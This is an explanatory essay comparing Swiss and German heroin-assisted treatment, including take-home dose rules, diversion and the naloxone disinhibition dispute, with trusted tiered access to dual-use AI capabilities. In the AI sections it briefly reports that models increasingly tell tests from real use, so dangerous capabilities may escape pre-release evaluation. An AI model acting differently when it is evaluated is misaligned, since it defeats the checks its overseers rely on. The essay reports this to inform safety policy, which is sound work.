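# Graduated access to dangerous AI capabilities, compared with take-home doses in heroin-assisted treatment

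## What are heroin-assisted treatment and tiered AI access, and why compare them?

Heroin-assisted treatment provides prescribed pharmaceutical heroin (diacetylmorphine, or Diamorphin in German law), along with medical and social care, to people with severe opioid dependence whom other treatments have not helped. Patients normally take the drug at a clinic while staff watch, though stable patients in Switzerland can earn the right to take some doses home. Tiered access gives users of an artificial intelligence (AI) system different capabilities depending on who they are and how the developer monitors them. For instance, a security engineer whose identity and employer the developer has checked might get help with attack techniques that an anonymous user would not.

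Heroin-assisted treatment and tiered AI access both require a supplier to decide who may have more of something useful and dangerous. Switzerland has faced that decision about heroin since 1994 and has recorded the results, whereas AI developers have only recently begun to face it.

### Opioid dependence and its ordinary treatment

Opioids are drugs that act on the same receptors in the nervous system as morphine. They relieve pain, give pleasure and slow breathing. Regular use builds tolerance, so the same dose has less effect and the person takes more. A dependent person keeps using despite the harm and has withdrawal symptoms after stopping. Tolerance fades when use stops, so after some weeks in prison or on a detoxification ward, a dose that the person once took every morning can be fatal. Opioid overdoses usually kill through respiratory depression, meaning breathing too slow and shallow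 to sustain life.

The ordinary treatment replaces the street drug with a prescribed opioid. According to *Nationale Statistik der Opioid-Agonisten-Therapie* (Labhart and Amos, 2025), the official Swiss count of these treatments, the main aims are to prevent overdoses and deaths, improve general health, stop infections such as HIV and hepatitis, and make patients' lives better. Abstinence can also be a goal, but 70% of those in treatment in 2024 had been in it for at least ten years. The prescribed opioid can itself kill, mainly at the beginning and the end of treatment. This is partly because a doctor does not yet know how much a new patient can tolerate, and a patient who has stopped treatment has lost tolerance.

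*New Approaches in Drug Dependence* (Mielau, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) compares the few medicines that doctors mostly choose among. Methadone activates the opioid receptors fully and must be taken every day. Buprenorphine activates them only partly, so it carries less risk of fatal overdose and causes milder withdrawal, but patients give it up more readily. In one comparison the review cites, 42.5% of buprenorphine patients were still in treatment after six months, against 69.6% of methadone patients. Buprenorphine may therefore protect fewer people in the end, even though it is safer dose for dose, because patients who drop out may well go back to street heroin. Slow-release morphine keeps blood levels steady for 24 hours and suits some people who respond badly to methadone or cannot tolerate its side effects.

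Labhart and Amos counted 14,995 people in ordinary Swiss treatment in 2024. Of these, 51% received methadone, down from 83% ten years earlier, and 33% received slow-release morphine. These figures exclude prescribed heroin, which is counted separately.

### Whom heroin-assisted treatment serves

None of this works for many people. Reviews from the 1990s, which Mielau and colleagues cite, found that 30% to 70% of patients left methadone treatment within two years. Others stay in treatment but keep injecting street heroin. Switzerland began prescribing diacetylmorphine to such people in 1994, as part of a study, and included the treatment in its revised Narcotics Act in 2011.

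Switzerland has strict entry conditions for heroin-assisted treatment. The Federal Office of Public Health, which licenses the institutions, the doctors and each patient, requires patients to be at least 18, to have been severely dependent on heroin for at least two years, to have failed at least two attempts at treatment, and to have suffered physical, mental or social damage from drug use. Its goals for treatment include a lasting bond between patient and clinic, better health, distance from the drug scene, and the conditions for permanent abstinence. However, when Meyer and Quinto (2025), in *Operational and clinical procedures of heroin-assisted treatment in Switzerland*, surveyed the head physicians of the country's 22 centres, only four of the 20 who responded named abstinence from all opioids as a typical goal of treatment.

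The medical reason for supervision is that diacetylmorphine can cause sudden respiratory depression. In outpatient trials, according to Mielau and colleagues, this happened after roughly one injection in 6,000. A patient who injects twice a day would experience it about once in eight years, but a busy clinic would see it regularly. Staff in the room can treat it, whereas it could be fatal for a patient alone at home.

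Heroin-assisted treatment programmes are small. The Federal Office of Public Health reports about 1,700 Swiss patients in 2021, in 22 outpatient centres and one prison. Meyer and Quinto give 1,801 for 2022 and say the number has stayed roughly level for two decades, which they attribute to quick uptake at the start, an ageing group of patients and fewer young people becoming dependent. New patients still enter treatment. *act-info Jahresbericht 2024* (Krizic, Balsiger and colleagues, 2025), the yearly report of the Swiss addiction-treatment monitoring system, records 165 people entering in 2024 and 147 leaving.

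Sources put the share of people the Swiss programme reaches at either 8% or 10% because they measure it against different groups. The health office's 8% is a share of all addicted people, while Meyer and Quinto's 10% is a share of those already receiving a prescribed opioid. Both percentages are consistent with the figures in a conference poster by SAMMSU, a Swiss medical association concerned with drug users. The poster gives 22,000 to 27,000 opioid-dependent people in the country, about 80% of them in treatment and about 1,800 on prescribed heroin.

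Germany has roughly nine times the population but fewer patients. The Bundesregierung's *Vierte Verordnung zur Änderung der Betäubungsmittel-Verschreibungsverordnung* (2024), an amendment to the prescribing rules that the federal government sent to the upper house of parliament in December 2024, reports about 1,500 patients in 14 facilities on 1 July 2023. They made up 1.8% of all German patients on a prescribed opioid, up from 0.3% in 2009. ABDA's *Substitutionstherapie* (2026), a data sheet from the German pharmacists' federation, puts the share at 1.9% of 78,800 patients in 2025, which is again about 1,500.

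The German government's amendment makes it easier to enter heroin-assisted treatment by lowering the minimum age from 23 to 18 and the required length of dependence from five years to two. Patients under 23 need a second doctor's confirmation. The government argued that the old limits delayed or prevented treatment that people needed to survive. It still expected only a small rise in patient numbers, because the clinics lack space and staff and fewer doctors hold the necessary qualification.

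### Dangerous capabilities in AI models

General-purpose AI models can write, translate, program and answer chemistry questions, among other tasks. A capability is dangerous if it could give real help to someone who wants to do serious harm, and dual-use if it also serves legitimate work. Most dangerous capabilities are dual-use, so developers cannot remove them without also hindering legitimate work.

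A hospital engineer might ask a model to find a flaw in the hospital's software in order to repair it before anyone exploits it. An extortionist looking for the same flaw might ask in the same words. In biology, a model that can explain why a virus culture keeps failing can help a vaccine laboratory, and potentially a novice trying to make a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, found different kinds of evidence for these two worries. For cyberattacks, there was evidence of actual misuse. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools in their operations. For biological weapons, the concern rested on tests. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not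 rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This is weaker than finding that the models would help, but it is a sensible point at which to start taking precautions against a weapon of this kind.

AI developers can report on attackers among their own users because most of the strongest models run only on computers that the developer owns or rents. Users send requests and receive answers, but never hold the model itself. The developer can therefore record each request and link it to an account. It can also filter requests and answers, withhold an answer, limit how much a customer may ask, close an account, or train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans are the model's safeguards, and a developer can set some of them differently for different accounts. In a trusted access programme, the developer verifies a user and then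 relaxes some restrictions for that user.

Nurses in a heroin clinic watch patients take the drug, whereas an AI developer can see the answers its model gives but generally has to guess what people will do with them. When people run their own copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer doesn't see the answers either. It never receives the requests, so it cannot filter them, and it cannot take back copies that people have already made.

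### Why both refusal and free supply are costly

Refusing heroin to everyone does not stop dependent people from using it. Mielau and colleagues cite a comparison in which street heroin users died at 63 times the expected rate and methadone patients at 8 times. Some of that difference may come from who enters treatment and who stays, but the difference is very large. They also cite a German analysis in which heroin-assisted treatment produced a net saving of €5,966 per patient per year, while ordinary treatment cost €2,069 more than it saved, largely because it did less to reduce crime. Withholding heroin from patients whom methadone has not helped therefore harms both them and other people.

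Loose supply is also costly. No country in this comparison sells heroin over the counter, so the closest evidence comes from opioid painkillers in the United States. One estimate in the same review puts the economic burden of prescription opioid overdose, abuse and dependence at $78.5 billion in 2013.

AI developers face the same kind of problem. If a developer blocks all work on software flaws, defenders lose a tool, and an attacker may switch to another model. Switching to another source after being refused by one is called displacement. For heroin, the other source is the street market. If the developer blocks nothing, it helps attackers as well as defenders. The developer also can't wait for certainty before choosing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed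 to serious harm.

Switzerland faced a similar dilemma. It admitted patients under study conditions, observed the results, and settled the law later. The main reason to compare the two is that the heroin programmes have three decades of data on what people did when a controlled supplier gave them more access.

This analogy could fail, however. A vial holds a known amount of a known drug, but a developer does not fully know what its own model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A dose is gone once somebody has used it, whereas a model's answer can be copied indefinitely. The patient bears most of the risk of a heroin dose, but the victims of a cyberattack are usually people other than the user. Half the Swiss centres have 12 employees or fewer, who see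 their patients day after day, while leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by the beginning of 2026. Any lesson from the clinic has to be checked against each of these differences.

### Three outcomes under the word "misuse"

Arguments about wider access often go wrong because "misuse" covers several different events. A programme can do well on one and badly on another.

The most obvious risk is that a person who has been admitted causes harm. A patient might inject the prescribed dose on top of street heroin and stop breathing, or a verified security researcher might use the extra capability to break into a company. Screening before admission and monitoring afterwards both aim to prevent this kind of harm. It is also the easiest to count, because the clinic or developer knows whom it has admitted.

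Diversion means that the drug, or the AI access, passes to someone it was not meant for. It happens even under supervision. Meyer and Quinto asked the Swiss centres how often patients had tried to carry off a dose they were supposed to take on site. Six of the 20 centres had noticed no attempts in the previous month, and most of the others had noticed a handful. One centre reported 90, all by three patients who tried almost every day. Those three patients account for more than half of the attempts in the survey, so the average of 0.27 attempts per patient per month is not typical of most patients. The average also leaves out attempts that staff failed to notice and does not cover doses taken home. A verified AI user can divert access by sharing a password or passing on answers, and a thief who steals the login can do so without the user's knowledge.

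Prescribing heroin may also change drug use across the population, including among people who have never been in the programme. It might make the drug look safer and so attract new users, an effect called disinhibition, or it might take away dealers' best customers and shrink the market where newcomers first encounter the drug. A clinic's own files are not enough to determine the overall effect, and national figures are hard to interpret. Drug deaths in Switzerland fell from over 350 a year in the 1990s to 121 in 2012, then rose to 188 in 2024, according to the Federal Office of Public Health's monitoring system. The number of patients on prescribed heroin hardly changed for most of that time, so the programme's size cannot by itself explain both the fall and the rise. An AI developer has even less evidence, because its records cover only its own accounts and it loses track of anyone who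 is refused and downloads an open-weight model instead.

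## What is the disinhibition concern, and how can it be tested?

Disinhibition is a rise in harmful use because access seems safer or more acceptable. If heroin use goes up after a clinic opens, that counts as disinhibition only if people used more because they came to see heroin as less dangerous or less shameful. Patients might take bigger doses because a nurse is in the room, or people outside the program might try the drug for the first time. A verified AI user might likewise attempt things that would have felt off limits on an ordinary account.

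Public health researchers usually talk about risk compensation. In *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking*, Underhill describes this as people taking more risks because they believe a technology protects them, and notes that opponents have used the idea to argue against the HPV vaccine, needle exchanges and pills that prevent HIV. Disinhibition is slightly broader because it also includes unprotected people who find the activity more acceptable than before.

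Economists talk about moral hazard, a term from insurance. A homeowner insured against water damage, for example, may put off repairing a leak. Jennifer Doleac, an economist who has studied the question for drugs, defines it in the Batten School's *Batten's Doleac to CNN* as "people will do more of something when it becomes less risky". Moral hazard depends on the person taking the risk actually having less to lose, whereas disinhibition depends on how risky the behavior seems. A clinic that made heroin seem safe without making it any safer would cause disinhibition without moral hazard. That would be the worst case, because people would use more heroin without any protection.

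Harmful use can also appear to rise for reasons other than people feeling safer. Through diversion, a prescribed dose reaches someone who may have wanted one all along. Displacement moves people between sources. For example, the introduction of a version of the painkiller OxyContin that was harder to abuse increased demand for heroin, according to Brookings' *Evidence for addressing the opioid epidemic*. A count of heroin users alone would have risen, although many of the new heroin users had only switched drugs. Selection means that the people a programme admits differ from those it does not. Heroin clinics admit people with severe problems, so their patients may look worse than other heroin users even if the treatment helps. A programme that saves lives also leaves more drug users alive, which raises the count even if nobody takes more risks.

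### Origins in car safety

The idea became famous through research on car safety. Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993) traces it to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber and says the economist Sam Peltzman developed it more fully in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had made several safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Peltzman studied trends in road deaths, allowing for economic and other influences. The result he was most confident in, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

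Peltzman's explanation was that better-protected drivers took more risks. Fewer people died inside cars, but more deaths among pedestrians and others outside them offset this. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a monograph from the same year, claimed only that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

Robertson (1977) disputed this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, citing studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. A later study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), used records of 236,000 individual vehicles in crashes from 1975 to 1978 instead of national trends. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, it linked the federal standards to far fewer occupant deaths per mile travelled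 and about 37,000 fewer deaths in all. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's explanation because that requires those collisions to increase.

The general idea remained credible after the dispute about cars, because people do compensate in some settings. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) reviews several examples. One study found that the effect for seat belts was small compared with the lives they saved. Another found that car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths. A third found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners. Because the effect varies so much, its size has to be estimated from evidence about the case at hand.

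### How much extra use cancels a safety gain

Suppose that people perform N risky acts a year, such as injections, and that each does an average amount of harm h. Total harm is then h × N. A safety measure cuts the harm per act by a share s, and people respond by increasing the number of acts by a share c. The new total is h(1 − s) × N(1 + c), which is lower than the old one only if (1 − s)(1 + c) is less than 1. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

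c < s / (1 − s)

If the measure halves the harm per act (s = 0.5), use has to double to cancel the gain. If it removes 90% of the harm (s = 0.9), use has to rise tenfold, but if it removes only 10%, a rise of about 11% is enough. Disinhibition is therefore a serious objection to measures that offer much reassurance but little protection, and much less so to those that make an act safer.

The increase c can come from existing users doing more or from more people taking part. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* sets out a formula by the drug-policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter that separates these: total harm equals harm per use, times use per person, times the number of users. If use per person rises by 25% and the number of users grows by 60%, total use doubles, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. When a drug becomes less harmful, the number of users can grow because more people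 start, fewer stop, or some who had stopped relapse.

The rule assumes that extra acts are as dangerous as existing ones, which may be wrong for heroin because new users have no tolerance. If each extra act does r times as much harm as an existing one, the threshold falls to s / ((1 − s) × r). With s = 0.5 and r = 4, a 25% increase in use would cancel the gain.

Who is harmed also matters. A padded instrument panel doesn't protect pedestrians, so for them s is zero and any increase in reckless driving is a pure loss. The same would be true of an AI safeguard that protected the user but not the victims of an attack.

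### A ledger for a whole programme

The break-even rule covers one group of people and one kind of act. A programme also affects people it never admitted, so its overall effect needs a longer sum:

Net harm avoided = harm avoided among those admitted − harm from diversion − harm from people newly drawn in

The numbers in this example are invented. A city's heroin clinics treat 1,000 people who would otherwise have a total of 100 serious overdoses a year. Supervision cuts the risk per injection by 70%, but patients inject 20% more often. They now have 100 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 36 overdoses a year, so the programme prevents 64.

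Some patients smuggle out doses, and these cause 10 overdoses among other people. Four of those people would have overdosed on street heroin anyway, so diversion adds six. The clinics also make heroin seem more acceptable, which leads 50 more people to use it. If they overdose at the rate the patients did before treatment, that adds five overdoses a year. On net, the clinics prevent 64 − 6 − 5 = 53 overdoses.

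That answer could change greatly over time. If the clinics drew in 50 new people every year, and each used heroin for ten years, the city would eventually have 500 extra users and 50 extra overdoses a year. The net benefit would fall from 53 to 8. An evaluation that stopped after one year would miss most of the extra overdoses.

The same calculation applies to a trusted access programme, except that much of the benefit would come from harm that verified users prevent for others, for example by fixing software before someone attacks it.

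### The dispute over naloxone

The best-known debate about disinhibition in drug policy concerns naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Naloxone competes for the receptors that opioids act on and has no potential for abuse itself (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024, *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*). This makes it a good test, because if handing out naloxone increases opioid use, the likely reasons are that people feel safer or that more of them survive.

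From 2010, American states made naloxone easier to obtain, often by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Because states did this at different times, Doleac and Mukherjee could compare changes in places that had adopted such a law with changes over the same period in places that had not yet adopted one, a method called difference-in-differences. They also controlled for lasting differences between places, nationwide changes, a straight-line trend in each state and other opioid laws.

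Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that naloxone access laws had increased opioid-related emergency room visits by 15%, arrests for possessing opioids by 17% and opioid-related thefts by 30%. Google searches for drug rehabilitation fell by 1.4%. Deaths did not change on average, although they rose by 14% in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee interpreted this to mean that naloxone made each use less deadly and that people responded with more or riskier use. In terms of the break-even rule, c had reached s / (1 − s). However, they acknowledged that they could not separate this response from the effect of more drug users surviving.

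Critics of the method included the statistician Andrew Gelman. In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018), he was suspicious of any argument in which a side effect outweighs the main effect. He also saw no clear pattern in the charts when he ignored the curves drawn through them, and he worried about time trends, but he did not say the conclusions were wrong.

Time trends are a serious problem here because states may have passed naloxone laws in response to rising deaths, as Doleac and Mukherjee pointed out. A comparison could then wrongly attribute the rise to the laws. Allowing for a straight-line trend removes steady growth but not a sudden acceleration. Doleac and Mukherjee found an 84% increase in Midwestern deaths involving fentanyl, a very potent opioid. The same increase would appear if fentanyl happened to spread there at about the time the laws took effect.

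The emergency room figures are also ambiguous. The blog Notes on Liberty observed that many people overdose without getting any medical help, so more visits could mean that more of them were reaching a hospital. Doleac and Mukherjee had anticipated this objection and argued that if bystanders were simply calling for help more often, deaths should have fallen. That is a reasonable reply, but it holds only if the laws put enough naloxone into people's hands to reduce deaths.

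They may not have done so. Before 2016 most naloxone came as an injection that required some training. Peet and colleagues found that laws adopted between 2010 and 2015 added only 1.41 pharmacy claims for naloxone per 100,000 residents per quarter. In a state of five million people, that is about 70 claims every three months, which seems too few to have changed drug use across the state. Perhaps deaths stayed level because s and c were both close to zero, rather than because two large effects cancelled out. However, pharmacy claims leave out kits that community groups gave away, and there could be many of these. A city programme in Baltimore distributed 2,515 kits in 2015, up from about 500 a year.

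Narcan, a naloxone nasal spray that anyone could use without training, came on the market in February 2016. Naloxone claims then rose by 9.20 per 100,000 in the states that already had the laws. Deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids fell in those states relative to other states, and more people entered treatment for opioid dependence. If disinhibition were strong, we would expect the opposite. However, the death figures exclude overdoses involving fentanyl, so they could also have fallen because users in those states switched to fentanyl faster than users elsewhere.

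*With a Little Help from My Friends*, a study of deaths from 1999 to 2014, does not fit this account. It linked naloxone laws to 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths, well before Narcan arrived. Doleac and Mukherjee responded that most states passed naloxone laws in 2014 or later, and that the monthly, local data in their own study were more precise. The effect of the early laws on deaths remains uncertain.

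The final version of Doleac and Mukherjee's paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), was milder. They removed "moral hazard" from the title and wrote in the abstract that naloxone has a clear and important role in reducing harm, but they kept their findings about theft and emergency room visits.

Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, then tried to replicate those findings. He reported that he could not verify the origin of the Google data, that some of the dates for the laws were wrong and that the statistical inference was invalid. He corrected these problems and used a triple-difference design, which adds another comparison group to help remove trends unrelated to the law. The increase in emergency room admissions disappeared. He called the result "a very precise zero" in an interview for *Replication Study Refutes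 Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*, published in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction. He also said that the hospital data had gaps for 15 states and that recorded opioid-related thefts were close to zero in 2015.

### Studies of individual drug users

*Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seven studies of people who received naloxone, with 2,578 participants in total. None of the five studies that measured heroin use found an overall increase. Of the four that measured overdoses, three found no change and one found fewer emergency visits among people prescribed opioids. None of the seven was a randomised trial, and few adjusted for other changes in participants' lives.

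Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this last problem in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*. They used repeated interviews with 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs and received naloxone training. Average injections per week rose 29%, from 10.0 in interviews before the training to 12.9 in those after it, but these averages are distorted because some people gave many more interviews than others. When the researchers compared each person with their own earlier answers, the increase shrank to 4%. After they also adjusted for factors such as housing, income, recent overdoses and the calendar period, they estimated a 9% decrease, with a margin of error from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase.

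The same interviews can suggest a worrying rise or a slight fall, depending on how carefully one compares them. The study did not measure the strength or quantity of each injection, so it could have missed people taking bigger doses without injecting more often. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also cite interviews with Americans in residential treatment. Some said that they or their friends had taken more risks when naloxone was around, while others said that nothing had changed. Naloxone can bring on withdrawal, which users find very unpleasant, so they have a reason to avoid relying on it.

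None of this covers people who had never used opioids. *Good News on Naloxone* summarises the closest evidence for that group, a national survey of American high school students from 2007 to 2019. Naloxone laws did not appear to increase the share of students who had ever used heroin or injected drugs, and when researchers did find a link, it was more often with a decrease.

The case for large-scale disinhibition from naloxone is therefore weak. It depends mainly on one analysis that did not hold up on re-examination, while studies of users, teenagers and the period after Narcan mostly provide evidence against it. A small effect could still exist.

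### What a good test would look for

The explanations for a rise in harmful use leave different traces, so researchers can often tell them apart if they collect the right data.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Disinhibition | People come to view the activity as safer or more acceptable, and then do more of it, especially where access widened most |
| Diversion | Doses or accounts from the programme turn up among outsiders |
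| Displacement | One source gains users as another loses them, with little change in the total |
| Selection | Those admitted already differed from others before they joined |
| Survival | More users are alive, but there are no more beginners and no more use per person |

Comparing the same people or places before and after a change is not enough, because a lot else changes at the same time. Dowd's *Essays on the Economics of Increasing Public Naloxone Availability* reports that opioid overdose deaths in the United States rose from 7.9 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 25.0 in 2022. Almost any American drug programme that began in 2013 would look disastrous in a simple before-and-after comparison.

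The error can also make a programme look more effective than it is. People often seek treatment when they are at their worst, and many would improve somewhat even if the treatment did nothing. Patients who earn take-home doses have already shown they are stable, so they will probably do better than average wherever they take their doses. For AI, wider access could instead be blamed for a rise in reported misuse that happened only because models became more capable or developers got better at spotting misuse.

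A control group solves much of this problem, since outside trends affect both groups. Random assignment is better still, as a researcher explained to Healio (2018). If chance alone decides who gets naloxone, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in behaviour is probably due to the naloxone. Where randomisation is impossible, researchers can compare patients with similar people on a waiting list, or regions that open clinics earlier with regions that open them later. They can also check outcomes that the programme should not affect. For example, if naloxone laws seemed to increase deaths from heart disease, the comparison would be flawed.

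However, even a perfect trial of patients would not show whether a heroin clinic draws in new users. Randomly admitting half the applicants shows what treatment does to patients, but everyone else in the city hears about the clinic regardless. To measure the effect on them, researchers have to compare whole cities or regions for years, because people may start using long after the clinic opens.

A study that finds no significant rise in use has not necessarily ruled out disinhibition, since a small study could miss a large effect. The margin of error matters more than statistical significance, and it only has to exclude increases big enough to cancel the benefit. In the Melbourne study, the margin of error allowed for a 20% increase in injecting. By the break-even rule, an increase of that size would outweigh the benefit of naloxone only if naloxone cut the risk of death per injection by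 less than about 17%.

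## How do Switzerland and Germany supervise heroin doses and decide who may take them home?

Swiss and German clinics give diacetylmorphine in much the same way, and since 2025 the two countries have admitted patients on similar terms. But Switzerland lets stable patients take home up to a week's doses at a time, or a month's in exceptional cases, while Germany requires patients to take every dose at the clinic, even after years of trouble-free treatment.

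### A day at the clinic

Patients on injected diacetylmorphine typically come in two or three times a day because the drug wears off within hours, whereas one dose of methadone lasts about a day. When a patient arrives, staff check for signs of intoxication, such as slurred speech or drowsiness, and may use a breath test for alcohol. Alcohol and sedatives slow breathing, as diacetylmorphine does, so taking the usual dose after them could be dangerous. Staff can reduce, delay or refuse the dose.

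A patient who passes the check receives the prescribed amount and injects it while a staff member watches, which also makes it harder to hide a dose and take it out of the clinic. The patient then stays for a while in case of respiratory depression.

Supervising doses takes a lot of staff. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's information sheet *Informationen zu den Gesuchen und Bewilligungen* requires at least two employees to be present in a clinic with up to five injection places. Larger clinics need at least three, including a nurse.

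Patients can also swallow the drug, but the liver then breaks down much of it before it reaches the rest of the body. The Deutsche Hauptstelle für Suchtfragen, the umbrella organisation of German addiction services, therefore considers diacetylmorphine poorly suited to oral use, though it still wanted a tablet for patients whose veins no longer allow injections. A swallowed dose acts more slowly and gives less of a rush, but it requires no needle and does not have to be sterile.

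Some Swiss patients take heroin through the nose instead. Bouzegaou (2023) presented early results for 52 of them in *Evolution du programme DAM*, a training talk for addiction doctors in Fribourg. After four weeks, 90.4% were still using the nasal form, and the average number of injections per week had fallen by 44.4%. There were no serious side effects. Four weeks is too short to tell whether patients will keep using the nasal form.

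### The three Swiss licences

Nobody in Switzerland can receive prescribed heroin until the federal health office has licensed the clinic, the doctor and the patient.

A Swiss clinic needs a licence from its canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state, before it can get a federal one, and it loses the federal licence automatically if the cantonal one lapses. Its team must cover medicine, nursing, social work and psychology. For every 100 patients, the Bundesamt für Gesundheit expects the equivalent of 1.7 full-time doctors and 1.7 full-time social workers or psychologists. The clinic must also protect its stock against theft, record how it orders and hands out the drug, submit an emergency plan, and take part in national monitoring.

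Doctors need cantonal permission and experience in addiction medicine to treat dependent people with narcotics. They must also say who will treat their patients while they are away, because any stand-in who prescribes diacetylmorphine needs the same licence.

Until 2023, doctors needed experience treating people with severe heroin dependence. In most cases they could get it only if they already held the licence, according to *Modification de l'ordonnance relative à l'addiction aux stupéfiants*, the Swiss interior ministry's explanation of that year's reform. Experience with other opioid treatments is now enough.

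The patient's licence depends on the four admission criteria: age, length of dependence, earlier treatment and damage from drug use. The health office can make exceptions in justified cases. A licensed doctor applies for the patient, giving the patient's name and address and where they will receive the drug. The canton can object, and its chief medical officer must sign a first application. A licence is renewable and lasts up to five years. Before 2023 the limit was two years.

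Many Swiss addiction organisations consider these criteria too rigid. They would replace all four with a single requirement that the person is dependent on heroin and has not responded well enough to other opioid treatments. Some also object that the age limit has no medical basis and delays treatment for young people who urgently need it. The government kept the criteria when it revised the rules in 2023 and mainly changed what patients could do after admission.

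### How the Swiss take-home limit rose

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Swiss patients could take doses home only as an exception. *Programme de prescription de diacétylmorphine DAM (héroïne pharmaceutique)* (Colliander, 2022), a presentation by a federal health official, lists three exceptions to dosing at the clinic: home delivery, hospital stays and take-home doses.

Before 2020, a patient could take home at most two days of oral doses. The patient had to have been in heroin-assisted treatment for six months without a break and have stable health and social circumstances. The last two urine samples had to contain no narcotics other than the prescribed drug, and the doctor had to judge the risk of misuse to be very low.

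The government relaxed the limit in September 2020 so that vulnerable patients could avoid travelling to clinics during the pandemic. Under the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über Betäubungsmittelsucht und andere suchtbedingte Störungen* (2020), a patient at special risk from Covid-19 could receive up to four daily doses, and all the old conditions still applied, including the urine tests. Doctors could give up to seven to patients with further risk factors, such as a second illness, and could also shorten the six-month wait for them. People often describe the emergency rule as allowing seven days of doses, but only this second group could receive that many.

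In return for the larger supply, the government required clinics to contact the patient at least twice a week to check that the patient was taking the doses as prescribed, and to report to the health office every quarter. The rule was due to expire at the end of 2021, but the government extended it until 31 March 2023.

A permanent version replaced it the next day. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, had adopted it early that year, as the law firm Walder Wyss reported in *Dispensing of pharmaceutically produced heroin is simplified* (2023). Article 13 of the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über Betäubungsmittelsucht und andere suchtbedingte Störungen* keeps supervised doses at the clinic as the general rule. A doctor may nevertheless give a patient up to seven daily doses at once if the patient

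- has been in heroin-assisted treatment for at least six months without a break,
- is sufficiently stable in health and social circumstances, and
- presents what the doctor judges to be a very low risk of misuse.

The government published this text as a provisional version, but the final version appears to set the same conditions. The health office's forms from April 2023 and Bouzegaou's talk in November 2023 both include them.

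The new rule covers many more people than the emergency one because patients no longer have to be at special risk from an infection. It is stricter in one respect, because doctors can no longer shorten the six-month wait themselves. They have to ask the health office to shorten it, for example when a patient's illness or job makes regular visits difficult.

A patient who has to travel for personal or professional reasons can receive up to a month's doses. The same requirements of six months and very low risk apply, but the patient must also be "particularly" stable, and the health office has to approve each case. The doctor applies using the Bundesamt für Gesundheit's *Gesuch um eine Bewilligung zur Mitgabe von Diacetylmorphin-Dosen* (2023), which requires the number and type of doses, the dates, the reason for the journey, the grounds for trusting the patient and a description of how the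 clinic will keep in touch. The interior ministry says a holiday can be a sufficient reason.

### Urine tests, contact and withdrawal

The 2023 rule no longer includes the urine condition. The Département fédéral de l'intérieur gave several reasons: some clinics lacked the facilities or money for tests, patients on other prescribed opioids did not have to be tested, and the tests were stigmatising. It also argued that the results do not show whether a patient is suited to take-home doses.

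That last argument is slightly overstated. Using cocaine or street heroin on top of the prescribed dose is riskier when nobody is watching, and a urine test could reveal it. But the test is poor at detecting diversion, because a patient who takes half of the prescribed heroin and sells the rest will still test positive. Without the test, the decision depends largely on how well the doctor knows the patient. The ministry expects doctors to consider the patient's family, work, medical condition and mental health, and the strength of the relationship with the clinic.

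The clinic must still contact take-home patients at least twice a week. If there is doubt about whether a patient is taking the doses as prescribed, the doctor must stop giving out take-home doses, even without proof of misuse. The patient can stay in treatment and go back to supervised doses, so if the decision is mistaken, the patient loses time and freedom but still gets the medicine. This makes it reasonable to act on suspicion. However, patients who expect to lose their take-home doses have a reason to hide a relapse from the people who could help them.

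The twice-weekly contact is also a limited check. A phone call may well reveal that a patient is confused, intoxicated or in trouble, but it can't show what happened to earlier doses. When the government consulted on the rule, one respondent wanted it deleted because nobody can verify from a distance that a patient has taken a dose. The canton of Appenzell Ausserrhoden complained that "contact" was too vague, and Geneva preferred to say that staff should ask about the doses rather than check them.

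### Doses at a care home, prison or pharmacy

The 2023 reform also lets clinics delegate the handling of doses to other institutions, including care homes, hospitals, prisons and pharmacies. Only a licensed doctor at the clinic may prescribe, and that doctor remains responsible for the treatment.

Bouzegaou distinguishes two tasks that a clinic can delegate. Administering means giving the patient a dose to use immediately, and handing out means giving one or more doses to use later somewhere else. A care home that administers every dose can therefore spare a frail patient several journeys a day without giving up supervision.

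The outside institution must have trained staff, suitable premises and proper instructions from the clinic. The clinic supplies daily doses labelled with the patient's name and immediately notifies the health office and the canton of each delegation. The health office can refuse a delegation or impose extra conditions on it, and institutions are free to decline the task.

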